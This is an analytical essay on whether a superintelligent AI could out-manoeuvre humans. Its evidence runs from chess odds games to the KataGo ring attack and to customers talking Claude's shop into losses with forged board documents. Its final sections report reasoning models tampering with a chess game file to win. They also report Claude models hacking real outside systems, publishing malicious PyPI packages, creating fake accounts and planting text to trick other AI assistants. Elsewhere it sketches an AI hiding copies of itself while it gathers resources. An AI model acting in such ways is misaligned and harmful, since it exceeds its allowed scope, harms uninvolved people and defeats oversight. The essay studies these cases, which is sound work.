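Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes facing a superior agent in a rich domain. He calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds and can't predict sharply what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board, but the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Even a perfect player is containable in a domain as small as tic-tac-toe, where anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw.

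In the strong form, the agent knows facts we don't, and we wouldn't recognize its strategy as good even if we saw it in advance. Yudkowsky imagines people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if you showed them a sketch of an air conditioner without explaining or running it, they would have no reason to think it would work, because they wouldn't know the physics.

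This affects whether defenders can catch their own mistakes. The French command in 1940 knew about the Ardennes and could have caught its mistake by rechecking why it had ruled out an attack there. Rechecking would not have helped anyone in the 11th century catch the mistake about the air conditioner, because the facts they needed were unknown. However, even a visitor from our own time could not have used the sketch without a compressor, refrigerant or electricity.

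A losing side might not notice that it was losing. In comments from 2016 on the website of the Future of Life Institute, Yudkowsky suggested that this had happened to Lee Sedol in the three games he lost to AlphaGo before winning the fourth. The program tried only to be certain of winning by half a point, so Sedol may have been falling further behind with each move while professionals thought the game was even. Yudkowsky presented this as a hypothesis that later programs would test.

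Yudkowsky also puts a number on his claim that almost all real-world domains are rich. He says we should assume at least a one-in-three chance that we couldn't contain any superintelligence with more options than a device that only reports which mathematical statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. That chance is high enough to matter for designing safeguards, which is his purpose, but it is a weak forecast of who would win a war. A domain counts as rich when we can't rule out a winning move, even if we don't know that one exists.

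### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Belief in Intelligence* that people can foresee the outcome of a conflict with an AI even if they can't foresee its moves. He gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't tell which way the friend will turn at the next intersection, but he can confidently predict that they will reach the airport. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about chess in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book. The page argues that anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat them, though only someone who played as well as Stockfish could predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AIs that act in the real world, whose success becomes easier to predict as they get smarter, even though their actions become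 harder to predict.

*Belief in Intelligence* also says the passenger has to know that his friend wants to get him to the airport, can plan well enough to do it, and knows the city. A long record of games answers the equivalent questions for Stockfish. An AI fighting its first war would have no such record, and people might not know what it wanted or how well it understood the terrain. Anyone forecasting its victory would have to rely on its performance at other tasks. The airport must also be reachable, because the friend's skill makes no difference if the only bridge is down.

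Surprising moves are not in themselves evidence of skill. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose he writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each move in each position, and a computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. If the probabilities are well calibrated, so that moves he rates at 10% occur 10% of the time, the computer will surprise him about as often as Kasparov does. But it will play much worse, because it will sometimes make dreadful moves that Kasparov would reject. If each move carries a 5% risk of a serious blunder, the computer has only a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without one. One reader of the essay added that a completely random opponent is also unpredictable, and that the more its moves surprise you, the surer you become of winning.

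Yudkowsky draws the same distinction in his account of uncontainability. An AI might search among possible solutions that people handle badly and still be less competent than they are overall. He thinks this describes most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats uncontainability as a form of unpredictability and relates it to results such as Rice's theorem, under which no general method can determine whether a program will show a particular kind of behavior. Such results apply to programs regardless of how intelligent they are.

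The defenders reply that they infer the AI's victory from its competence and expect its surprising moves to follow from that competence too. This is consistent, but it leaves the AI's competence as the only evidence that it would win. Unpredictability separately prevents people from preparing specific countermeasures. That would be a problem even with a mediocre AI, since a move nobody foresaw could do as much harm if the AI found it by luck as if it had planned it.

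### Whether more possibilities favor the better mind

In *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, Ted Sanders draws a less alarming lesson from chess. (ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, such as a chess program, and AGI is artificial general intelligence.) AlphaZero could probably beat all the world's grandmasters combined, but it found no shortcut to victory. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts could understand most of its moves. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. Sanders expects a superhuman general AI to be similar. If someone asked it for a fusion power plant, it would start from known ways of confining plasma, run imperfect simulations and plan experiments, all more efficiently than people do.

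Yudkowsky replied in the comments that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in domains that are more complicated and less well understood. At one extreme, no superintelligence could beat a short program at tic-tac-toe. At the other, 21st-century Russia could easily defeat all of 11th-century Earth with tanks or nuclear weapons, although both populations are the same species. He places chess between the two but much closer to tic-tac-toe.

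Go gives this reply some support. Another reader of Sanders's post pointed out that Go programs now play openings unlike those of 2015, including early corner invasions that people had considered bad, and that human players have copied them. Chess programs changed human play much less. If superhuman play looks ordinary in tic-tac-toe, somewhat unfamiliar in chess and more so in Go, it might look stranger still in the real world, though three board games are weak evidence for this. The main developer of KataGo, a leading Go program, estimates that a top professional who starts with two extra stones can play it on even terms in a slow game.

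Another reader noticed a flaw in the Russian example. Russia would bring its whole economy along, and two hundred people with modern knowledge but no equipment might not conquer anyone. The same reader thought, much as Barak and Edelman do, that intelligence could reach diminishing returns sooner in complicated domains.

A simple model shows that both sides may be right. In it, the true values of possible plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A planner thinks of *N* plans and chooses the one that looks best. The correlation between how good plans look and how good they are is *r*, which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. On average, the chosen plan's true value is *r* × *M*, where *M* is the average true value of the best of *N* plans. *M* is 1.54 for 10 plans and 3.24 for 1,000. In the first two rows of the table, the AI's *r* is 0.8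 and the humans' is 0.5. In the last row, chaos has reduced both to 0.1. All these settings are invented.

| Contest | AI's plan | Humans' plan | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed: only 10 plans exist, and both sides consider them all | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Open: AI considers 1,000 plans, humans consider 10 | 2.59 | 0.77 | 1.82 |
| Open and chaotic: same numbers of plans, poor judgment on both sides | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

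Opening the contest roughly quadruples the AI's lead, as its defenders expect. Adding chaos then shrinks the lead below its size in the closed contest. Openness therefore helps the better mind only while that mind can still tell good plans from bad ones.

In the model, inventiveness alone also has limited value when the values of plans follow a bell curve. Considering a hundred times as many plans only about doubles the value of the AI's choice, because outstanding plans are so rare. Inventiveness would matter more if a few plans were worth vastly more than all the others, as the atomic bomb was in 1945. If plan values follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, for example, the same increase in search makes the best plan about ten times as valuable. So the argument for the AI depends heavily on whether there are a few exceptional moves that people have missed.

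Sanders doubts that a general AI would find more and better moves, at least in fields people understand well. He thinks we know the physics of energy so well that people would already have at least considered any power source a superintelligence built. One of his readers answered that living things are made of molecular machinery far beyond anything in our factories, so some exceptional possibilities clearly exist. That is good evidence that matter can do more than we have made it do, but it doesn't show how many years of experiments an AI would need before it could build anything comparable.

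### Positions with no winning move

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks that people picture a superintelligence as the hero of a television series, who always escapes because the writers have arranged a way out. In his view, the real world often has no clever solution. A superintelligence left with only its king and pawns would lose at chess to a casual player. In StarCraft, he thinks a 30-second head start would probably be enough for great human players to beat an AI consistently, since the AI may think a hundred times faster but its units don't move any faster. He compares a single AI trying to conquer the planet to a StarCraft player who starts with one worker unit on a map already covered with enemy bases.

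Hoel gives no results from actual games, but an amateur chess player has tried something similar against Stockfish 14. His rating was around 1100, and the usual formula gave him about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. With Stockfish's queen removed, he won nine games out of ten. He avoided gambles and traded pieces whenever he could. By the usual point values, he began with 39 points of material against 30, a 30% advantage. Trading all the knights and bishops would leave him with 27 against 18, a 50% advantage, and give Stockfish far fewer ways to trick him. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, it beat him about 20 times before he managed a draw, and he needed some 30 more games to get his first win.

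But Stockfish was a poor choice for this test. It assumes that its opponent will reply perfectly, so it doesn't set traps that only a weaker player would fall into, and its developers never prepared it to start a game without a queen. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports similar trouble with the project's own networks, which are based on AlphaZero's design. They seemed to "hallucinate" a missing bishop back onto the board. The project's volunteers then trained networks specially for games in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces. According to a post in the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the resulting program tends to choose the trickiest move over the strongest and avoids trading pieces, the opposite of the amateur's method.

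These versions of Leela do far better. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that one of them started without a knight against Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, and beat him 14–2 in fast games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a tougher test, with prize money and 90 minutes or more per player. Leela played without a rook, moving at blitz speed on a home computer running up to 12 games at once, and still won more than half its games. The organizers compared the players' moves with Stockfish's choices and found that every player who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97%. In 2026 the project offered $300 to the first titled player to win a series of fast games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters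 failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, won 20–14.

| Engine | Handicap | Human opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | Queen | Amateur, about 1100 | Human won 9 of 10 |
| Stockfish 14 | Two bishops | Same amateur | Two wins each |
| Stockfish 14 | Rook | Same amateur | First human win after about 50 games |
| Leela | Rook | 17 players averaging 2166, slow games | Leela won 18, humans won 5, 8 draws |
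| Leela | Knight | Nakamura, fast games | Leela 14, human 2 |
| Leela | Queen for a knight | Xiong, fast games | Human 20, Leela 14 |

Hoel is right that some positions are hopeless, but people had misjudged where those positions begin. Sanders estimated that AlphaZero without its queen would play at a strength of about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily. By late 2025, the Leela Chess Zero project reported that a person needed nearly the strength of an International Master, around 2400, just to break even at blitz against Leela without its queen. People made this error in a game they had studied for centuries, which is a reason for caution about any claim to know how large a material advantage would keep people safe from an AI.

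The online results probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat. Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, suspects that people who start winning move on to harder settings while those who keep losing play again, and that many people hurry because the program plays quickly. Playing without a rook, Leela performed about 600 rating points better in blitz than in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela also had the usual advantage of game programs, a huge number of practice games.

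A comment on Gillen's post shows how simplifying the game helps the side with more material. The commenter, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, played nine against Leela, which started each one without its bishops and knights. He lost most of them, drew one by stalemate and finally won one. He concluded that superhuman search is much more powerful in a large space than in a small one. Without bishops and knights, Leela soon had so few possible moves that he could check each one himself.

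The same consideration applies to people who want to change the rules in a war with an AI. A side that is less inventive but better supplied should usually want the contest to have fewer possibilities, whereas optimists imagine people opening it up with moves that are new to the AI. Cutting an AI's power or network connections would be a good move mainly because it would leave the AI with few options.

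Defenders of the AI's advantage also answer Hoel that an AI, unlike a chess player, could choose when the conflict begins. A smart agent with few resources would avoid open conflict while it gathered money, made allies and hid copies of itself. Hoel says that a superintelligence would recognize a no-win situation, which gives it a reason to wait. One of his readers thought people were more likely to hand over control voluntarily, as one decision after another became easier to leave to a machine. If so, the starting position that matters is the one on the day the conflict begins, and by then the AI might have many more resources. Waiting is also risky, because people may discover what the AI is doing or replace it with a newer system.

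### What "superhuman" assumes

The argument for the AI relies on defining a superhuman general agent as one that thinks better than people do. If "superhuman" means better than people at everything, including war, the agent wins by definition, and the argument shows nothing about machines that anyone might build. Hoel doubts that such an agent is possible. He compares intelligence to biological fitness, where adapting to one environment often makes an organism less suited to others, and expects AI to develop into many specialized systems.

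Yudkowsky argues against a similar doubt in a parable, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, believes that strong players have different strengths, so nobody in the "top tier" can be better than anyone else there. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master, Mr. Assi, and loses badly. He then proposes that they form a team and cover each other's weaknesses. A neighbor explains that one number can summarize many different skills because, if one player usually beats a second and the second usually beats a third, the first will probably beat the third.

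This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that varied strengths always balance out. But Mr. Assi concedes that the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth", and he is certain that Mr. Humman knows many things he doesn't. A war is fought on the Earth, where useful knowledge is spread across billions of people. Mr. Assi needed only one kind of skill to be better than Mr. Humman at chess, but an AI that was better than humanity at everything would need to match the best person in every trade and region, or find ways to do without their knowledge.

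Defenders can also drop the claim that the AI would be better than people at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra rooks that can't accomplish anything, because Black can safely keep moving the king back and forth. A beginner can see that the game is a draw. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the point where the rules declare a draw after fifty moves without progress, and Leela does no better. Yet no human can compete with Stockfish over a whole game. Similarly, an AI might be worse than people at some tasks and still defeat them.

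This version of the argument is more believable, but the AI's lead is no longer true by definition. The argument's defenders have to show that the AI is better at the tasks that decide a conflict, and that people can't steer the conflict toward tasks the AI does badly. Stockfish's blind spot for blocked positions survives partly because those positions are rare. One reader noted that the developers test every change in games the engine plays against itself, and that teaching it to recognize them had not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. An opponent who could choose the starting position would find the blind spot much more useful.

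## What happened when people changed the game on a machine

Few opponents can steer Stockfish into a blocked position, but in other contests people have had more control. They rewrote the rules or found a way of playing that was new to the machine. How long this helped them depended largely on how the machine learned.

A *frozen* machine can't learn after its training ends, so a trick that beats it once will keep working. A *retrainable* machine stays the same during a contest, but its makers can improve it before the next one. An *adaptive* machine changes its behavior during play in response to events. The label depends on how people use the machine. A Go program may be frozen during a match and retrainable over a year, and a language model whose internal settings never change can still adapt by keeping notes.

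### New rules

In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered a tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller with a fleet that his program EURISKO had helped him design. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat had never played the game before he arrived. Each player had a budget of one trillion credits and could build a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, which allowed about 10^50 designs.

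The program described in Lenat's *EURISKO* began with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships, altered it, and simulated battles between the variants. After each battle it compared the winning fleet with the losing one and turned the differences into new design rules. One rule favored values just short of the limits in the regulations. After 1,300 hours of computing, the fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. Most other entrants brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, EURISKO's side lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank five. After four exchanges it had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

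Part of the fleet's strength came from loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit did no harm. The fleet also had a tiny, unarmed ship that ordinary enemies couldn't hit. If the battle went badly, the other ships could withdraw behind it, repair themselves and start again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who surrendered without firing. Lenat's *Nature of Heuristics II* adds that EURISKO used warships as its fuel tankers, so damaged ships could trade places with fresh ones. The rules explicitly allowed the exchange, but players had used it only in desperation.

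The directors changed the rules for 1982. They banned repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship nearly useless. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. In 1981 that would have been too little time for EURISKO to find a winning fleet, but many of its general design rules still applied, and it won again with a fleet of fast, unarmored ships. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole was to have a ship sink itself when damaged so that it wouldn't slow down the rest of the fleet.

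The new rules therefore didn't give people an advantage for even one tournament. The organizers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. Excluding the machine worked, unlike changing the rules, but only because Lenat agreed to stay out.

This is the best historical evidence that changing the game favors the more inventive side, but EURISKO was not inventive on its own. Lenat read its results every 12 hours or so, removed bad ideas and rewarded good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and wrote that "neither party could have won alone". Human players weren't far behind, since a similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981.

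Lenat may also have had more than a week's warning. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, drafted changes that included dropping repairs and giving every shot some chance of hitting. A copy from February 1982 survives in a computer directory labeled with Lenat's initials, so he probably knew months ahead what the organizers were considering. Unlike an enemy in a war, the organizers also provided the final rules in writing before the first battle, however late, so EURISKO could simulate them.

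After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the computer engineer Omar Syed set out to design a game that used a chess set but would be harder for computers, and in 2002 he came up with Arimaa. A player moves up to four steps a turn, and Wu, in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, puts the average number of legal moves at about 17,000. Having so many options hinders people too, but Wu points out that the pieces move only one square per step, so the board changes slowly and people can plan ahead and picture patterns of good moves. Captures are also harder to force than in chess, which makes long-term judgment more important.

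Every year the best Arimaa program played three strong humans for a prize of at least $10,000. According to the Arimaa website, people won 82 of 97 games in the eleven matches from 2004 to 2014. In 2015 Wu's program Sharp won 7–2. Humans had kept their advantage for 13 years after the game's invention, even though programmers knew the rules and could prepare for each match. People had also learned faster at the start, winning 8–0 in 2004, when nobody had more than two years' experience of the game.

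That is better evidence for the optimists than Traveller is. Still, most of the delay came from how slowly people wrote the programs. A handful of people did most of the development, and Sharp used the same basic search method as chess programs. In fast games against its own earlier versions, it gained at least 200 rating points before the 2014 match and 400 more before the 2015 one. A player rated 600 points higher should score about 97%. Two years after Sharp's win, AlphaZero was teaching itself board games in less than a day, so a new board game would probably not keep people ahead for 13 years now.

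Some advantages lasted much less time. In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) describes how professionals playing poker against Libratus sometimes found lines of play that it hadn't worked out. Its makers ran more calculations on those lines while the players slept, so a discovery might help for only one day. OpenAI Five, a team of programs for the video game Dota 2, won 99.4% of its games online. But whenever the game's developer added characters, items or maps, the researchers had to modify the model through what they called "surgery", because retraining it from scratch would have cost too much. In one match, the audience chose a poor set of characters for it. The program kept using its usual tactics, which didn't suit those characters, and played badly.

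### Strange play under the old rules

Wu later wrote the Go program KataGo (Chessprogramming wiki, *David J. Wu*), which became the best-known example of a superhuman machine with a weakness that people can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could easily beat the new program.

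The attack exploits how KataGo judges rings of stones. In Go, a group of stones dies if the opponent surrounds it and it has no secure space inside. The attacker lets KataGo build a chain that closes into a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A competent human would notice the danger many moves earlier.

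Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and used it in 2023 to win 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. This is close to ideal for optimists, because an amateur defeated a machine that no champion could beat, by playing in a way its training had not covered.

However, an attacking program found the weakness by playing more than a million games against a version of KataGo that couldn't learn from any of them. Strong human players who had practiced with programs like KataGo for years had missed it. People who hold a copy of an AI could search it for weaknesses in the same way, but they would lose this advantage if they didn't know which system they were fighting. According to an article in The Conversation on AlphaStar's StarCraft results, DeepMind had the program play anonymously online so that people couldn't exploit weaknesses from earlier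 games.

Repairing KataGo was difficult. Its developers added examples of the ring attack to its training, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues, tested that defense and two others. The researchers trained a new attacker against each repaired program. The new attacker won 91% of games against the version trained on ring positions. A second version had been through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving, and it still lost 81%. A third, which used a different kind of neural network, lost 78%. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring. The defenses stopped some of the older attacks, but more than a year after Pelrine's games, retraining had not removed the underlying weakness.

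Such a problem should be easy to fix in Go, because the rules never change and a computer can generate as many practice games as it needs. The result is therefore evidence against assuming that superhuman average skill brings reliable defense. It also shows how much the attackers depended on repeated attempts, since each new attacker trained against an opponent that did not change.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the book his article comes from, Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Engineers spent six days with a group of Marines, training a system to detect people approaching. On the seventh day they put the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. It detected none of the eight. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled as they went, and one disguised himself with branches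 from a fir tree and walked.

The system had learned what a walking person looks like, and none of the Marines looked like one. A human guard might never have seen a moving box either, but would wonder why it was moving. Hunter and Bowen think machines lack this kind of reasoning, called abduction, and this machine did lack it. The Marines kept their advantage for the whole test, which lasted only one day. Engineers could have added somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the Marines could then have tried something else. The side that can improvise always moves first against a machine that learns only when someone retrains it.

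### Talking a shopkeeper out of its stock

People have also exploited a language model's ability to hold a conversation, which KataGo and the detector lacked. In 2025 Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office, an experiment it called *Project Vend*. The model set prices, ordered goods and dealt with customers, most of whom were Anthropic employees. They talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, and got it to stock metal cubes that it then sold at a loss. Over about a month the shop's net worth fell from around $1,000 to less than $800.

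Reporters at The Wall Street Journal did more damage when they tried a version in their newsroom later that year. One used more than a hundred messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine, after which it made everything free. It also gave away a PlayStation it had bought for marketing. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then supplied a newer model and a second AI to act as chief executive. The reporters forged documents in which a board of directors suspended the chief executive's authority, and prices went back to zero. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt.

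These were unlisted moves in the ordinary sense, since shopkeepers don't normally expect customers to invent a board meeting. The machine also adapted, which made things worse, because it changed its prices in response to what people told it, whereas an opponent can't influence KataGo's play by making false claims.

Anthropic got better results in its own offices with later models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, which had better tools and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weekly losses became rare, but staff could still talk the system into mistakes. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a future date until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The improvement took months and came partly from new procedures, so it doesn't show how much the models themselves had learned to resist such persuasion.

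The shop's model also differed from an enemy because its makers had trained it to be helpful, and the people cheating it were the customers it was supposed to please. An AI fighting those people would have no such reason to trust them, though it might still believe a good forgery, as human generals have.

### Learning the rules during play

Researchers have tried to measure adaptation directly. In 2019, DARPA started a program called SAIL-ON to develop AI that copes with unexpected changes. A University of Southern California researcher who took part wrote in The Conversation that his group built a version of Monopoly whose rules can change without warning. Players normally collect $200 for passing the starting square, but after the change they have to pay a wealth tax there. A person would soon start keeping cash for the tax. A program that had learned to buy property aggressively might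 run out of money first and need many games to adjust.

The test compares an AI's results before and after the change. In the article's hypothetical example, an AI that won 80% of its games before the change and 25% after it has a lot of room to improve. The research program's most useful idea may be that a team could build the AI or the changing environment, but not both, so the people who built an AI couldn't prepare it for the surprises. His group also hoped that an AI would recognize a change it couldn't handle and call a human operator, which an AI at war with people couldn't do.

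ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, gives the player no instructions. The player must experiment to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but as of May, two of the leading models scored less than half a percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation identified several common failures in 160 recorded attempts. Models sometimes understood an action's local effect but misunderstood the game as a whole. They also kept wrong ideas and dropped correct ones.

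Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* give the results for July and September, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports those published in December.

| Model | Results from (2026) | Standard setup | With the maker's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | By May | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | By May | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
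| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The two columns of scores differ in how much information the model retains. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model got past the first level in the standard setup. With the memory features on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. So much of the earlier failure came from losing information between moves. This also suggests that an opponent could weaken an adaptive machine by erasing its records between encounters, which would remove much of what it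 had learned.

With those features, GPT-6 Astra also learned from less experience than people did. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players took on each level. Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep learning from less experience than machines even after machines could finish the games. In another setup, Astra could write code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added combat and moving patrols, and wrote a second program to check its predictions against what happened.

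This comparison has limits. The people in it weren't chosen for their skill at puzzles, so experts might do better. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games once the format was public. The Decoder raised this possibility about Claude Opus 5, which only tied with two other models on a private set of puzzle games. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) notes that users were reporting faults in GPT-6.2 Astra when it became the first model to reach 100%.

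The more serious limit is in the games themselves. Each has a closed set of rules, though the player doesn't know them in advance. The rules don't change once the player has found them, the same action in the same position always has the same effect, and no opponent lies or changes the rules in response. ARC Prize itself says the test doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and Faisal reports that its successor, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas as well as the discovery of existing rules. Still, Kasparov's claim that nothing transfers automatically from one game to another is hard to apply to models that learn an unfamiliar game faster than the typical person who solves it.

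### Which machines the optimists' examples concern

| Case | Kind of machine | How long people's advantage lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller, new rules in 1982 | Retrainable, with a human partner | Not even one tournament |
| Arimaa | Retrainable | 13 years |
| Gaps in Libratus's poker | Retrainable | About a day each |
| Dota 2 updates | Frozen until engineers changed it | Until the next "surgery" |
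| Ring attack on KataGo | Frozen in play, retrainable between versions | More than a year, despite repairs |
| Marines and the detector | Frozen | The whole test |
| Claude's shop | Adaptive | Months, shrinking with newer models and procedures |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Adaptive | About six months from launch |

In the examples that best fit the optimists' story, KataGo and the Marines, the machines could not learn while people were beating them. Kasparov's complaint about AlphaZero and its bishops is also about a program that can't adapt during play. The optimists are right about such machines, and an army that relied on one would be taking a serious risk. But a general agent able to threaten humanity would presumably learn during the conflict.

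An invented example shows how much that matters. Suppose people have a trick that raises their chance of winning an encounter from 10% to 90%, and there are ten encounters. If the machine never changes, they can expect nine wins. If its makers fix the fault after three encounters, they can expect 3.4, and if the machine adapts after the first, 1.8. Even to have a 90% chance in the first encounter, they need to know the trick before the conflict starts. Pelrine knew his because a computer had already found it by playing a million games.

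Claude's shop is the optimists' strongest example, because it involved an adaptive machine and people who were free to try anything. They succeeded just by talking to it, without a million attempts or a copy of the model to practice on. But the models were from 2025, when the best systems were presumably still failing at the kind of game in ARC-AGI-3. Those games also test how quickly a system learns, which is a different skill from knowing whom to believe, and they don't include deception such as forged documents. To settle the matter, someone would have to test a current model with a good memory and no tendency to please people against opponents who can both deceive it and change the rules as they go, which none of these cases did.

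## Whether AI systems look for moves outside the game they are given

In most of those contests, people changed the game and the machine had to respond. The argument for the AI also assumes that a general agent would change the game, as a chess player might by drugging an opponent or switching the pieces. EURISKO exploited loopholes, but only in rules it had been given. More recent systems have acted outside the rules without anyone suggesting it. This shows that they will sometimes leave a game, but we need other evidence to judge whether they are good at finding moves that people have missed and at choosing among them.

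### Tampering with a chess game

*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess test run in early 2025 by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems. Palisade told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine so strong that they had almost no chance of beating it by playing chess. Each model could type commands on the computer where the game was running, and was supposed to enter its moves through a small program. But the same computer held the file that recorded the position, and the model could edit it.

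OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 45 of 122 attempts and won seven times that way. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 of 74. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before acting. One method was to overwrite the file with a position so bad for the engine that it resigned. In one game, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which don't reason at length first, tried to tamper only after a hint that normal play would fail.

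Seven wins in 122 games is about 6%, which is poor but much better than a language model could expect from playing Stockfish honestly. Editing the game file took little imagination, since the file was easy to reach and people have been editing saved games for decades. The reasoning models recognized without being told that they would lose if they kept playing. The older models could also tamper once someone had pointed this out. A losing side has to notice that it is losing before it looks for moves outside the game, so noticing is a real part of this ability, but a smaller part than inventing a new move.

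The setup also pushed the models toward cheating. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that models in Palisade's experiment could not both be honest and succeed, whereas nothing in the paper's own experiment forced that choice. Palisade's results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would look for a way around the rules when it had a fair chance of winning within them.

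### Attacks on real systems

The cases from 2026 are more serious because the targets were real. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to retrieve secret data from a target machine. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

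The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models. It decided to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python programs. This required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. The model searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a number and tried to use credentials for online payment services. When this failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of its package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

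The other three incidents went differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts and stopped when it realized they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after trying and failing to abort its task.

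The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026, in a test where it had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe run, it attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others will install. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how it submitted a harmful change to a stranger's open-source project, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and planted text meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused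 no real-world harm.

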